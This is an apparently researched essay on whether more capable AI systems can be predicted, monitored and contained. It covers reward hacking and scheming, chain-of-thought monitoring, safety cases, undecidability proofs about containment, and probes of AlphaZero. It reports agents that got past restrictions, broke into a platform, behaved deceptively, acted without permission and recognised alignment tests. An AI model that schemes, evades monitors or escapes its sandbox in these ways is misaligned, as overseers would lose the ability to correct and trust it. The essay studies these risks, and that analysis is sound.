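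AI could also supervise AI. In the comments on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a reader proposed starting with a trustworthy person and having each trusted assistant help oversee the next. Byrnes called this a valid counterargument and revised the post, but he still doubts that it would work. If an agent has spent six months building a company, a slightly weaker supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without knowing what the agent learned in that time. Checking one decision in a thousand might then take almost as much work as redoing the project. This is less of a problem when a result can be checked on its own, as a mathematical proof can.

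### Does useful ability require solving reward hacking?

Another commenter on the April 2025 post argued that companies will have to solve much of the problem anyway. AlphaZero could become superhuman because chess and Go leave almost no room for reward hacking. On open-ended work with a flawed reward, an agent would learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, and its real ability would stop improving. To keep improving it, companies would have to solve reward hacking, and they could use the solution to make AI safe.

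Byrnes replied that they could give a person a reward button and tell that person to wait. If the task is to make a billion dollars, the person presses the button only after the money has arrived and they have checked how the agent made it. This is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, and Byrnes thinks it would work commercially until the agent could seize the button. It removes the failures that someone eventually notices, and a company can make a lot of money without removing the rest. The commenter objected that waiting for human judgement would throw away most of the value of automation. Byrnes disagreed, because people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

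He does not think the button would work for research on AI safety itself. The agent would learn to produce convincing arguments, and he takes the field's long-running disagreements as proof that bad arguments often convince people. The commenter was more hopeful, because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

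## The view that prediction is a matter of measurement

Many of the people who build and test today's leading models would agree with Byrnes that nobody understands these models well, but they think developers can still forecast a system's behaviour well enough if they measure the right things before each increase in capability. Several companies have written this idea into their safety policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting when precautions fall short.

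Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a version of this view that concedes a lot to the pessimists.

### What Pachocki thinks nobody understands

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times and produces a system too complex for anyone to describe fully. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they cannot explain what the whole system will do. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and admits that the results sometimes surprise the company.

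Even a system's capability is hard to measure. A Go program's skill can be summarized by an Elo rating, but a language model has thousands of skills, and training improves the easily measured ones faster than the rest. A model can therefore be far better than any person at one task and worse than most at another. Pachocki points out that a model doesn't need to beat people at everything to be very useful or very dangerous.

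His main concern is *generalisation*, or how a system's training carries over to new situations. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do the task it was given) from value alignment (whether it keeps to good principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar). He thinks the two main ways developers train for good behaviour are both fragile.

One way is to score the model's actions against written principles during RL, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average but depends on whether training covered similar situations. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits.

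The other way relies on pretraining and steers the model towards the well-behaved characters it learned from human writing. Pachocki warns that enough RL on very hard tasks can undo this. The model may still produce decent-sounding thoughts but bend them to justify whatever gets the task done. Byrnes imagined something similar happening over thousands of years, but Pachocki thinks it has probably happened already, in security incidents involving another company's model.

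### Monitoring generalisation

With a good theory of generalisation, developers could predict from a model's training how it would behave in new situations. Pachocki says they have no satisfactory theory and are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Instead, they have to put the model in new situations and observe it. He calls this monitoring generalisation, and considers the ability to check alignment arguably more important, for now, than the methods for producing it.

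OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought. The company rewards the result of the reasoning and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. Because training doesn't score the written reasoning, a model that considers cheating gains nothing directly by leaving the idea out. Byrnes argues that penalties for visible misbehaviour teach an agent to avoid being seen, and OpenAI's rule is an attempt to keep one source of evidence free of that pressure. The company hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to avoid coming under pressure to supervise that reasoning later.

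Reading a model's written reasoning can't reveal a bad tendency that the model acts on without writing anything down. Pachocki claims only that it lets developers monitor the extra capability the model gains from that reasoning.

### What would make him slow down

Pachocki would have developers slow down when their ability to check a model falls behind what the model can do, even if they haven't caught it pursuing a bad goal. In September 2026 he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He sees one strong argument for moving quickly anyway, which is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI.

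In November he made the condition more concrete. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains his proposal that developers agree on a capability limit and not cross it until monitoring has reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. Perplexity, together with other measurements, would set the limit. Its logarithm is

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

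Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text held back from training, and $p$ is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores use natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that scored 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 and writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

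OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since backed the idea. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

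OpenAI has already slowed down several times. In August it paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

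The cancelled release is a good example of the approach working, because the tests found the problem before the public had the model. The two pauses are weaker examples because both came after agents had got past their restrictions, though early evidence of Astra's hacking ability also contributed to the August pause.

### Safety cases

People who hold this view want developers to bring their measurements together in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments, evidence and scope (the system and uses it covers). The developer has to show that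 the system is safe enough, and a lack of evidence that it is dangerous does not show this.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument. For a coding agent, they would go roughly like this:

- The agent could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The evidence comes from tests of its capability.
- It might be able to, but safeguards would stop it. The evidence comes from people or other AIs trying to defeat the safeguards.
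- Safeguards might not stop it, but it would not try. This needs evidence about its propensity.
- People can no longer judge the matter themselves, but AI advisers with a good record say that the agent is safe.

As systems become more capable, developers can no longer use the earlier arguments and have to rely on the later ones, which are harder to support. If an agent fails a hacking test while trying its best, that is fairly direct evidence that it can't hack. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence that an agent can be trusted, for the reasons Byrnes gives.

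Developers have mostly discussed safety cases for releasing a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, applies the idea to RL runs, because an agent that can use tools may do damage while it is still learning. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a team writes the case before the run begins. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The executives responsible for training also answer for the case in their performance reviews.

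The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the case should cover. To improve alignment, developers check the training tasks for places where cheating would earn reward, and adjust the grading to penalise it. They also track whether the model recognises tests, and can block a run if the results cross set thresholds. For containment, they use partly trained versions of the model to look for ways out of the sandbox, the closed computing environment where it trains. A live monitor looks for harmful actions and can pause the run automatically, and the team stores the agents' records where nobody can alter them.

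OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes the difficulty to the new complexity that appears at each level of capability. An engineer who has tested a wing under several loads can use physics to predict how it will behave under the loads in between, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a large training run from a small one.

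The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, since a list can include only the risks someone has thought of. He would also count a model's attempt at something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because the attempt is evidence about the model's propensities even when the safeguard works.

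OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company had begun using safety cases by mid-November and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review from Oxford, finds no stable scientific consensus in the wider field and says that AI companies' practices often conflict with established risk management.

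### Predicting results instead of actions

The academic version of this view is older and more general. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) defines AI predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate "key validity indicators of present and future AI ecosystems". A validity indicator measures how well things turn out, such as whether an answer is correct or an action is safe. An ecosystem can be as small as one person using one system for one task. The forecaster can be a person or another model.

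Zhou and colleagues think it makes more sense to predict a generative model's performance or safety than every step of its behaviour, because such models are often meant to produce something new. In Go, for example, Elo ratings can be used to predict how likely a player is to win without predicting the player's moves.

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish how predictable a system is from how well it performs. Suppose two systems each process 80% of a company's invoices correctly. The first makes its mistakes at random, so the best forecast for any invoice is an 80% chance of success, which gives an average squared error of $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$. The second fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and on no others, so a forecaster who knows this makes no errors. The company can send the foreign-currency invoices to a person and safely leave the rest to the second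 system, but it would have to check every invoice the first system processes.

On this definition, an experience-trained system could invent strategies that no human would think of and still be predictable. But someone has to choose the right indicators. In the earlier fitness example, perfect forecasts of steps, sleep and heart rate would have missed the damage to the user's knee.

### If the measures weaken

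Critics mainly worry that these measurements will become less reliable as the systems improve, which is when developers will need them most. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely less than it used to on reading the chain of thought. He has told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts will keep getting harder (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, fears that models may recognise alignment tests, aim for a good score and behave differently in real use (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

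Perplexity has a different weakness. It measures pretraining and largely misses what RL adds, which is a serious problem for systems that learn from experience. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own chart, although they are almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress that reasoning models made in those years. Perplexity would be even less informative about a system with no pretraining at all, like the one Ineffable Intelligence plans. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity leaves out the gains from written reasoning, which is presumably why he wants other measurements alongside it.

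OpenAI answers, in part, that developers can improve their tests as they go. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that failed during internal use in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. This is sensible, but it is another instance of Byrnes's debugging loop, and it fixes only the failures that somebody notices.

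Pachocki's proposed limit is a better answer. If developers agree to stop when monitoring becomes too weak, their measurements only need to stay reliable long enough for them to notice the decline and stop. They can test a monitor on cases where they know the model misbehaved and count how many it catches. But those cases include only the misbehaviour that developers have found or provoked, so a monitor could do well on them and still miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

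A company also has to be willing to stop. Altman and Brockman write that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They want shared rules for these reasons.

### Where the three views part

Silver and Sutton rely on correction, Byrnes expects correction to fail, and Pachocki wants measurement to show when it is safe to continue. They disagree, or depend on different answers, about six questions:

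1. What can anyone prove about a more capable system in advance? Pachocki doesn't expect a theory of generalisation soon, and Sutton thinks it is intractable to model another mind fully. A proof that covered even part of a system's behaviour would reduce the need for both correction and testing.
2. Can people learn the concepts that a machine has discovered for itself? Silver and Sutton want agents to go beyond human ways of thinking, but people will find it hard to correct work they can't follow.
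3. Will written reasoning stay readable? Silver and Sutton expect agents to find better mediums for thought than human language. OpenAI's plan needs the reasoning to stay readable, or something to replace it.
4. What does interpretability add? Pachocki hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal activity can make up for some of what the text no longer shows. If they could also detect goals that an agent was hiding, they would weaken Byrnes's argument considerably.
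5. Do training and tests show how a system will behave in use? A safety case depends on this. Byrnes thinks they will stop doing so once an agent can plan around its developers.
6. Can people judge the results of work they could not have done themselves? Silver and Sutton trust people to report whether they are satisfied. Byrnes thinks that is enough for making money but not for AI safety research, which Pachocki hopes to automate.

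## What mathematics says about predicting a more capable system

Two sound mathematical arguments suggest that nobody can predict a system more capable than themselves, but people often take them to prove more than they do. The first is that to know every move a better player will make, you would have to play as well as they do. The second is that no method can answer certain questions correctly for every possible program.

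### Predicting the result without the moves

Early in his career, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it and told him that no one could write it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named a more general problem after Vinge and explained it in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*.

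Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict all its moves, but they still knew it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty* means being less sure of a capable agent's actions but more sure of their outcome.

The Elo formula puts numbers on the second half of this. If a player's rating is $D$ points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

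$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has a probability of winning of about 0.91, and a player rated 800 points above has a probability of about 0.99. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 1,446 points above that of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, so the formula predicts that it would lose to that version about once in 4,100 games.

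Suppose the weaker player also tries to predict the stronger player's moves. If they have a 90% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, they will predict all 40 moves of a game about 1.5% of the time. If the chance is 50%, which is roughly how often AlphaGo Zero's network agreed with professionals, they will predict all 40 about once in a trillion games. Someone rated 800 points lower can therefore be nearly certain that they will lose and have almost no chance of predicting every move.

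You can be surer that Deep Blue will beat you than of which moves it will make. Yudkowsky explains why with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On every turn, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, as AlphaGo's move 37 was. Your confidence in Deep Blue comes from knowing how it chooses moves, which your probabilities don't include.

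Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI safety, turns the point about moves into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. That person could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. He adds that AlphaZero's developers were in the same position as Deep Blue's. As a rule of thumb, he expects surprise to grow with the gap in intelligence.

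His proof rules out only the claim that someone can predict every decision. A person can predict many of a stronger player's moves, especially forced ones. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so a superintelligence could not surprise them by playing better.

The more serious difficulty is that the reassuring half of the argument depends on knowing the system's goal. We can predict that Deep Blue will win because we know its goal is to win. If Byrnes is right that RL will tend to give agents goals their developers did not intend, a developer might correctly predict that an agent will achieve its goal but not know what that goal is.

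### Trusting a design

People can sometimes guarantee something about all of a system's actions without predicting any of them. A chess program that chooses only from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, provided the code that produces the list is correct. To know this, you have to understand that code, but you don't have to play chess well.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hoped to find guarantees of this kind for much more capable systems. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises *Vingean Reflection*, in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares considered an agent that designs its own, smarter successor. The agent can't check each action the successor will take, because an agent that could do so would already be as smart as the successor. It has to approve the design for more abstract reasons, much as Deep Blue's programmers trusted the program because they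 knew how it searched. Expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't capture this kind of reasoning, so Fallenstein and Soares turned to agents that rely on formal proofs. They didn't expect real systems to work entirely this way, but thought proofs were the best available model of abstract reasoning.

Suppose the successor acts only after proving that its action is safe. The first agent would like to conclude that everything the successor does will be safe. To do that, it has to accept that whenever a proof of safety exists, the action really is safe. Löb's theorem gets in the way. If $\Box X$ means "there is a proof of $X$" and $\vdash$ means "the system can prove", then

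$$\text{if}\ \vdash \Box X \rightarrow X,\ \text{then}\ \vdash X$$

In other words, the system can prove "if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true" only if it can already prove $X$. If both agents use the same proof system, the first can trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it could have proved this itself. The web post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* explains that this seems to force the first agent to predict the specific action after all.

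Researchers have found ways around Löb's obstacle, though some created new problems. Under one early proposal, an agent could put off its work forever, because at each step it trusted its future self to achieve the goal. Later proposals avoid this. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. Amin's approach, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, is more practical. If a program may change itself only when the change comes with a proof, people can prove things about it even though it keeps rewriting itself.

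This research shows that people can prove some things about a system more capable than they are, but only with a precise description of the system's design and of what counts as safe. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search themselves, whereas developers of a language model write only the training procedure. A proof about that procedure may establish very little about the goals of the network it produces.

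### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The argument from computation goes back to Alan Turing, who asked in the 1930s whether some method could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop or run forever. This is the *halting problem*, and no such method exists. Suppose someone had a program $H$ that always gave the right answer. They could write another program that runs $H$ on the new program's own code. The new program would run forever if $H$ predicted that it would stop, and stop if $H$ predicted that it would run forever, so $H$ would be wrong either way.

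Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* if no program can answer every case correctly in a finite time. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that this is true of checking programs for any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. For example, it is undecidable whether a program ever outputs the word "yes". The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

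Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They took up Yampolskiy's earlier advice that people should never let an AI out of confinement, and asked whether testing it first could guarantee that releasing it was safe. Their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can take any program and input, and always tell correctly whether running them would harm people.
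2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Nobody needs to know whether $T$ will stop.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs $T$ on $I$ without any contact with the outside world. If $T$ stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if $T$ stops, and never does if $T$ runs forever.
5. Give HaltHarm to Harm. The answer also tells you whether $T$ stops.
6. This would work for every $T$ and $I$, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

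Suppose, for example, that $T$ checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. HaltHarm is then dangerous only if such a number exists. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to find out whether one does, and Harm would have to answer that question to determine whether HaltHarm is safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by adding an assumption. They argue that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that at least one thing it can do must be harmful. Perfect containment is then impossible because it would require solving the harm problem in general.

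### One program instead of all programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that developers do not need to judge every possible program. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers routinely prove things about particular programs, including operating systems, and can write programs to be easier to check.

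Very small programs show that a question with no general method of solution can still be answered in a particular case. A *busy beaver* is a program for a simple theoretical computer that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program its size. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an early version of a paper by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, reports that the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, while about 40 rivals remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that this program is the five-state busy beaver. The proof took years of work and many separate techniques, even though each program fits on a single line.

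CSER's reply needs a qualification, because the proof still applies, across all possible inputs, to a single program that runs whatever code people give it. CSER suggests that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but current AI agents write and run code all the time, so that would be a serious restriction. Stopping every run after a fixed time would restrict them less, and it would avoid the proof, which depends on programs that might run forever.

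Developers can also accept an imperfect checker. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking the machine whenever it would cause harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A cautious checker could instead allow only what it can prove safe and block everything else, including many harmless actions. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and safety cases likewise require developers to show that a system is safe. The checker's practical value depends on how much useful work it would block. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might have only a very small error rate.

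They are less optimistic about formal verification, which they say works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. A machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to take in the state of the world. That requirement seems a stronger objection than the theorem does. Their proof assumes a precise definition of harm, and nobody knows how to write one for an agent that acts in the world.

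Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem. Two programs can give identical outputs while one of them writes a secret in its memory and erases it before answering. An observer who can see the memory could learn the secret, so only the other program is properly contained. Containment therefore depends on more than outputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. Fox says this leaves open whether containment is decidable, but he still suspects it isn't. He is probably right, because a variant of HaltHarm could run $T$ first and write the secret in its memory only if $T$ stopped.

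### Simulating a system and understanding it

Questions about what a program will do within a time limit are decidable. We can find out whether a program will do something harmful in its first million steps by running it in isolation for a million steps and watching. But the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in computer science, implies that no general method can answer such questions for every program much faster than running it. Each run also covers only one input, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ possible instructions of 100 words.

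Real computers also have finite memory, so a program that receives no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, this makes the halting problem decidable for them. But one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible states, so this decidability is of little practical use.

Predicting a program's moves by running a copy of it is consistent with Vingean uncertainty, because whoever does so is then playing as well as the program. In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its calculations on paper. They could, but if a program examines 100 million positions before a move, a person checking one position a second would need more than three years to predict that move. Even then, they might have no idea why the move was good.

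Someone who understands a program can predict its output with much less computation than running it would take, even for inputs nobody has tried. Consider a program that adds the numbers from 1 to a million. A computer running a copy of it performs the million additions and gets 500,000,500,000. Someone who knows that the sum from 1 to $n$ is $n(n+1)/2$ gets the same answer in one step, and can also answer for every other $n$. The theorems show only that no method is guaranteed to find such a shortcut.

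To predict the original, a copy also needs the same inputs, and for an agent working in the world those include whatever people will do next week. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an experiment in which an automated search was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on its board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the circuit would have missed this unless somebody had thought to include radio waves. They conclude that when mistakes could be catastrophic, even extensive testing isn't enough without a formal understanding of why the system should work.

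### Checking whether an agent has kept its goal

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) applies similar mathematics to an agent that works for a long time and may drift from its goal. In the paper, an *anchor* is any point where trusted information enters the system from outside.

The first result concerns a monitor that reads only the agent's internal record. Suppose a coding agent has to update a particular service and identifies it by a nickname. The nickname may lead to the right service or the wrong one, but the agent receives identical messages either way. The monitor sees the same record in both cases, so it must give the same verdict and will be wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help, however intelligent they are. Telling the two cases apart requires reliable information about which service the nickname refers to.

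This assumes that such a pair of cases can occur and that the monitor has no other access to the world. Li and colleagues say that people have to establish the first assumption for each system. It may fail for a proof checker, whose record can contain everything needed for a verdict.

Li and colleagues' second result is another version of the halting argument. They imagine a system that simulates a program one step at a time, follows its original goal until the program stops, and then switches to another goal. The system keeps its original goal forever only if the program never stops, so no algorithm can correctly predict whether every such system will do so. The proof assumes unlimited memory and running time. Li and colleagues note that, under these assumptions, simulation can still check whether a system keeps its goal for any fixed period.

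Since nobody can certify all such systems in advance, they recommend checking during operation and work out how often. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least $p$, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that $L$ units in a row are correct is at least $p^L$. To keep this at or above a target $\tau$, the longest stretch between checks is

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

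With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, that allows 13 units. Raising $p$ to 0.99 allows 68. The calculation assumes that $p$ holds in every situation the model covers. If an agent behaves well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave, a success rate measured on its earlier work could be badly misleading.

Li and colleagues conclude that human judgement is indispensable, but the mathematics supports only the narrower claim that some checks need outside information. They acknowledge that a sensor or a database could sometimes provide it. A person also can't get around the halting argument simply by being human. Their case for human judgement rests on the view that people or institutions should decide what AI is for.

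### What remains possible

Together, these results show that no test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever cause harm. They also make it unrealistic to expect people to foresee every action of a system that chooses actions better than they do. Javed's remark that two equally complex systems cannot model each other is reasonable if he means that they cannot predict each other in full detail and in real time.

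These results don't rule out proving that one system will never do one particular thing. Developers could make such proofs easier by limiting what the system can do, how long it can run and what it can change about itself. The mathematics leaves open whether a system restricted enough to check would be useful enough to build. It also leaves open whether a large trained network has shortcuts like the formula for adding numbers, and whether people could find them.

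A convincing positive answer would be a proof that a system trained mainly by RL, and better than people at some open-ended job, never takes a clearly defined harmful action on any input it could receive. The proof would have to take far less computation than running the system on every input. A convincing negative answer would be a theorem showing that any such proof takes about as much computation as trying every input. The theorem would have to be about the networks companies actually train, rather than programs in general.

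## What people have understood of systems that taught themselves games

The theorems leave open whether a large trained network contains shortcuts that people could find and use to predict it. Board games and puzzles are the best place to look for them. Some of the strongest game-playing networks learned with little or no human data, so if one contains a human idea, it didn't learn that idea from people. People also know these games well enough to recognise an idea when they find it.

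### What a probe shows

A network like AlphaZero's consists of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers called *activations*. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, and none of the activations is labelled. A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to the activations to test whether a concept they already have can be read from them.

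Suppose the concept is whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. Researchers collect many positions, use ordinary chess software to find the right answer for each, and record the activations $z$ at one layer. They then look for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that bring

$$g(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

as close as possible to the right answers. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a concept measured on a scale, such as the safety of the king, they leave $\sigma$ out. The network itself stays as it was. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small number of activations. Finally, the researchers test the probe on new positions. A score of 1 means it is always right, and 0 means it does no better than guessing.

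The board position already determines whether the queen can be taken, so a layer can only put that information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers therefore fit the same probe to the raw board and to an untrained network for comparison. If the probe scores much higher on the trained network than on either of these, training has made the concept easy to extract, and the later layers could extract it as easily as the probe does.

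A high probe score doesn't show that the network's later layers read the concept. The probe may also have found something that is only correlated with the concept. For example, a probe for danger to the king might be detecting whether the queens are still on the board. A low score is ambiguous too, because the network may hold the concept in a form too complicated for a weighted sum to capture. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's output changes.

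### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes to every layer of AlphaZero's network at many points during a million steps of training. They took many of the concepts they probed for from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written scoring formula, and programmed 116 more themselves. For most concepts, they fitted the probe to about 100,000 positions from human games.

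McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues could read many of the concepts from the network, including whether the player is in check and whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. To represent the checkmate threat, the network has to work out something about a move that nobody has played yet. An earlier version of the study (2021) also reports that a probe at the tenth layer accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

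Most of this appeared early in training. Many probes scored poorly until about step 32,000, roughly 3% of the way through, and then improved quickly. AlphaZero's evaluations began to reflect piece value first, and king safety and piece mobility later. Standard openings appeared between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached similar conclusions without the probes. Before seeing the other results, he looked through random samples of games between versions from different stages of training. He thought that the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in judging king safety. His agreement with the probes is more convincing than either result alone, since a grandmaster and a weighted sum are unlikely to be wrong in the same ways.

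In 12 of the positions where the probe and Stockfish disagreed most, the probe rated the position as better for White than Stockfish did. White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because Stockfish's search will find it a moment later, but AlphaZero's network had apparently already accounted for it.

But much remained unexplained. Some concepts, many involving pawns, were hard to read at any layer. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. Most concepts became no easier to read after about the tenth layer, so the second half of the network was either choosing moves or computing something not on the list of concepts.

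McGrath and colleagues also tried working without a list of concepts to look for. They broke the activations of each layer into 36 recurring patterns, 720 in all, and tried to interpret them. One pattern in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. They could not interpret most of the patterns in the later layers. In all of this work they studied the network alone, without the search that AlphaZero adds when it plays.

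### Teaching grandmasters something new

A list of human concepts can find only human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the others. They started from AlphaZero's search, which explores many sequences of moves and prefers one. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence, and $z_t^{-}$ the activations at the same point of a sequence the search rejected. The team looked for a list of weights $v$, most of them zero, such that

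$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

Whatever $v$ measures stays higher throughout the preferred plan, so it may be part of why that plan is preferred. When a plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the candidate concepts this produces could be meaningless or already familiar to people. To filter out the meaningless ones, the team showed examples of each concept to another AI agent that didn't have it, and kept the concept only if the agent then got better at similar positions. To filter out the familiar ones, they compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from human games, and kept concepts containing information found only in AlphaZero's.

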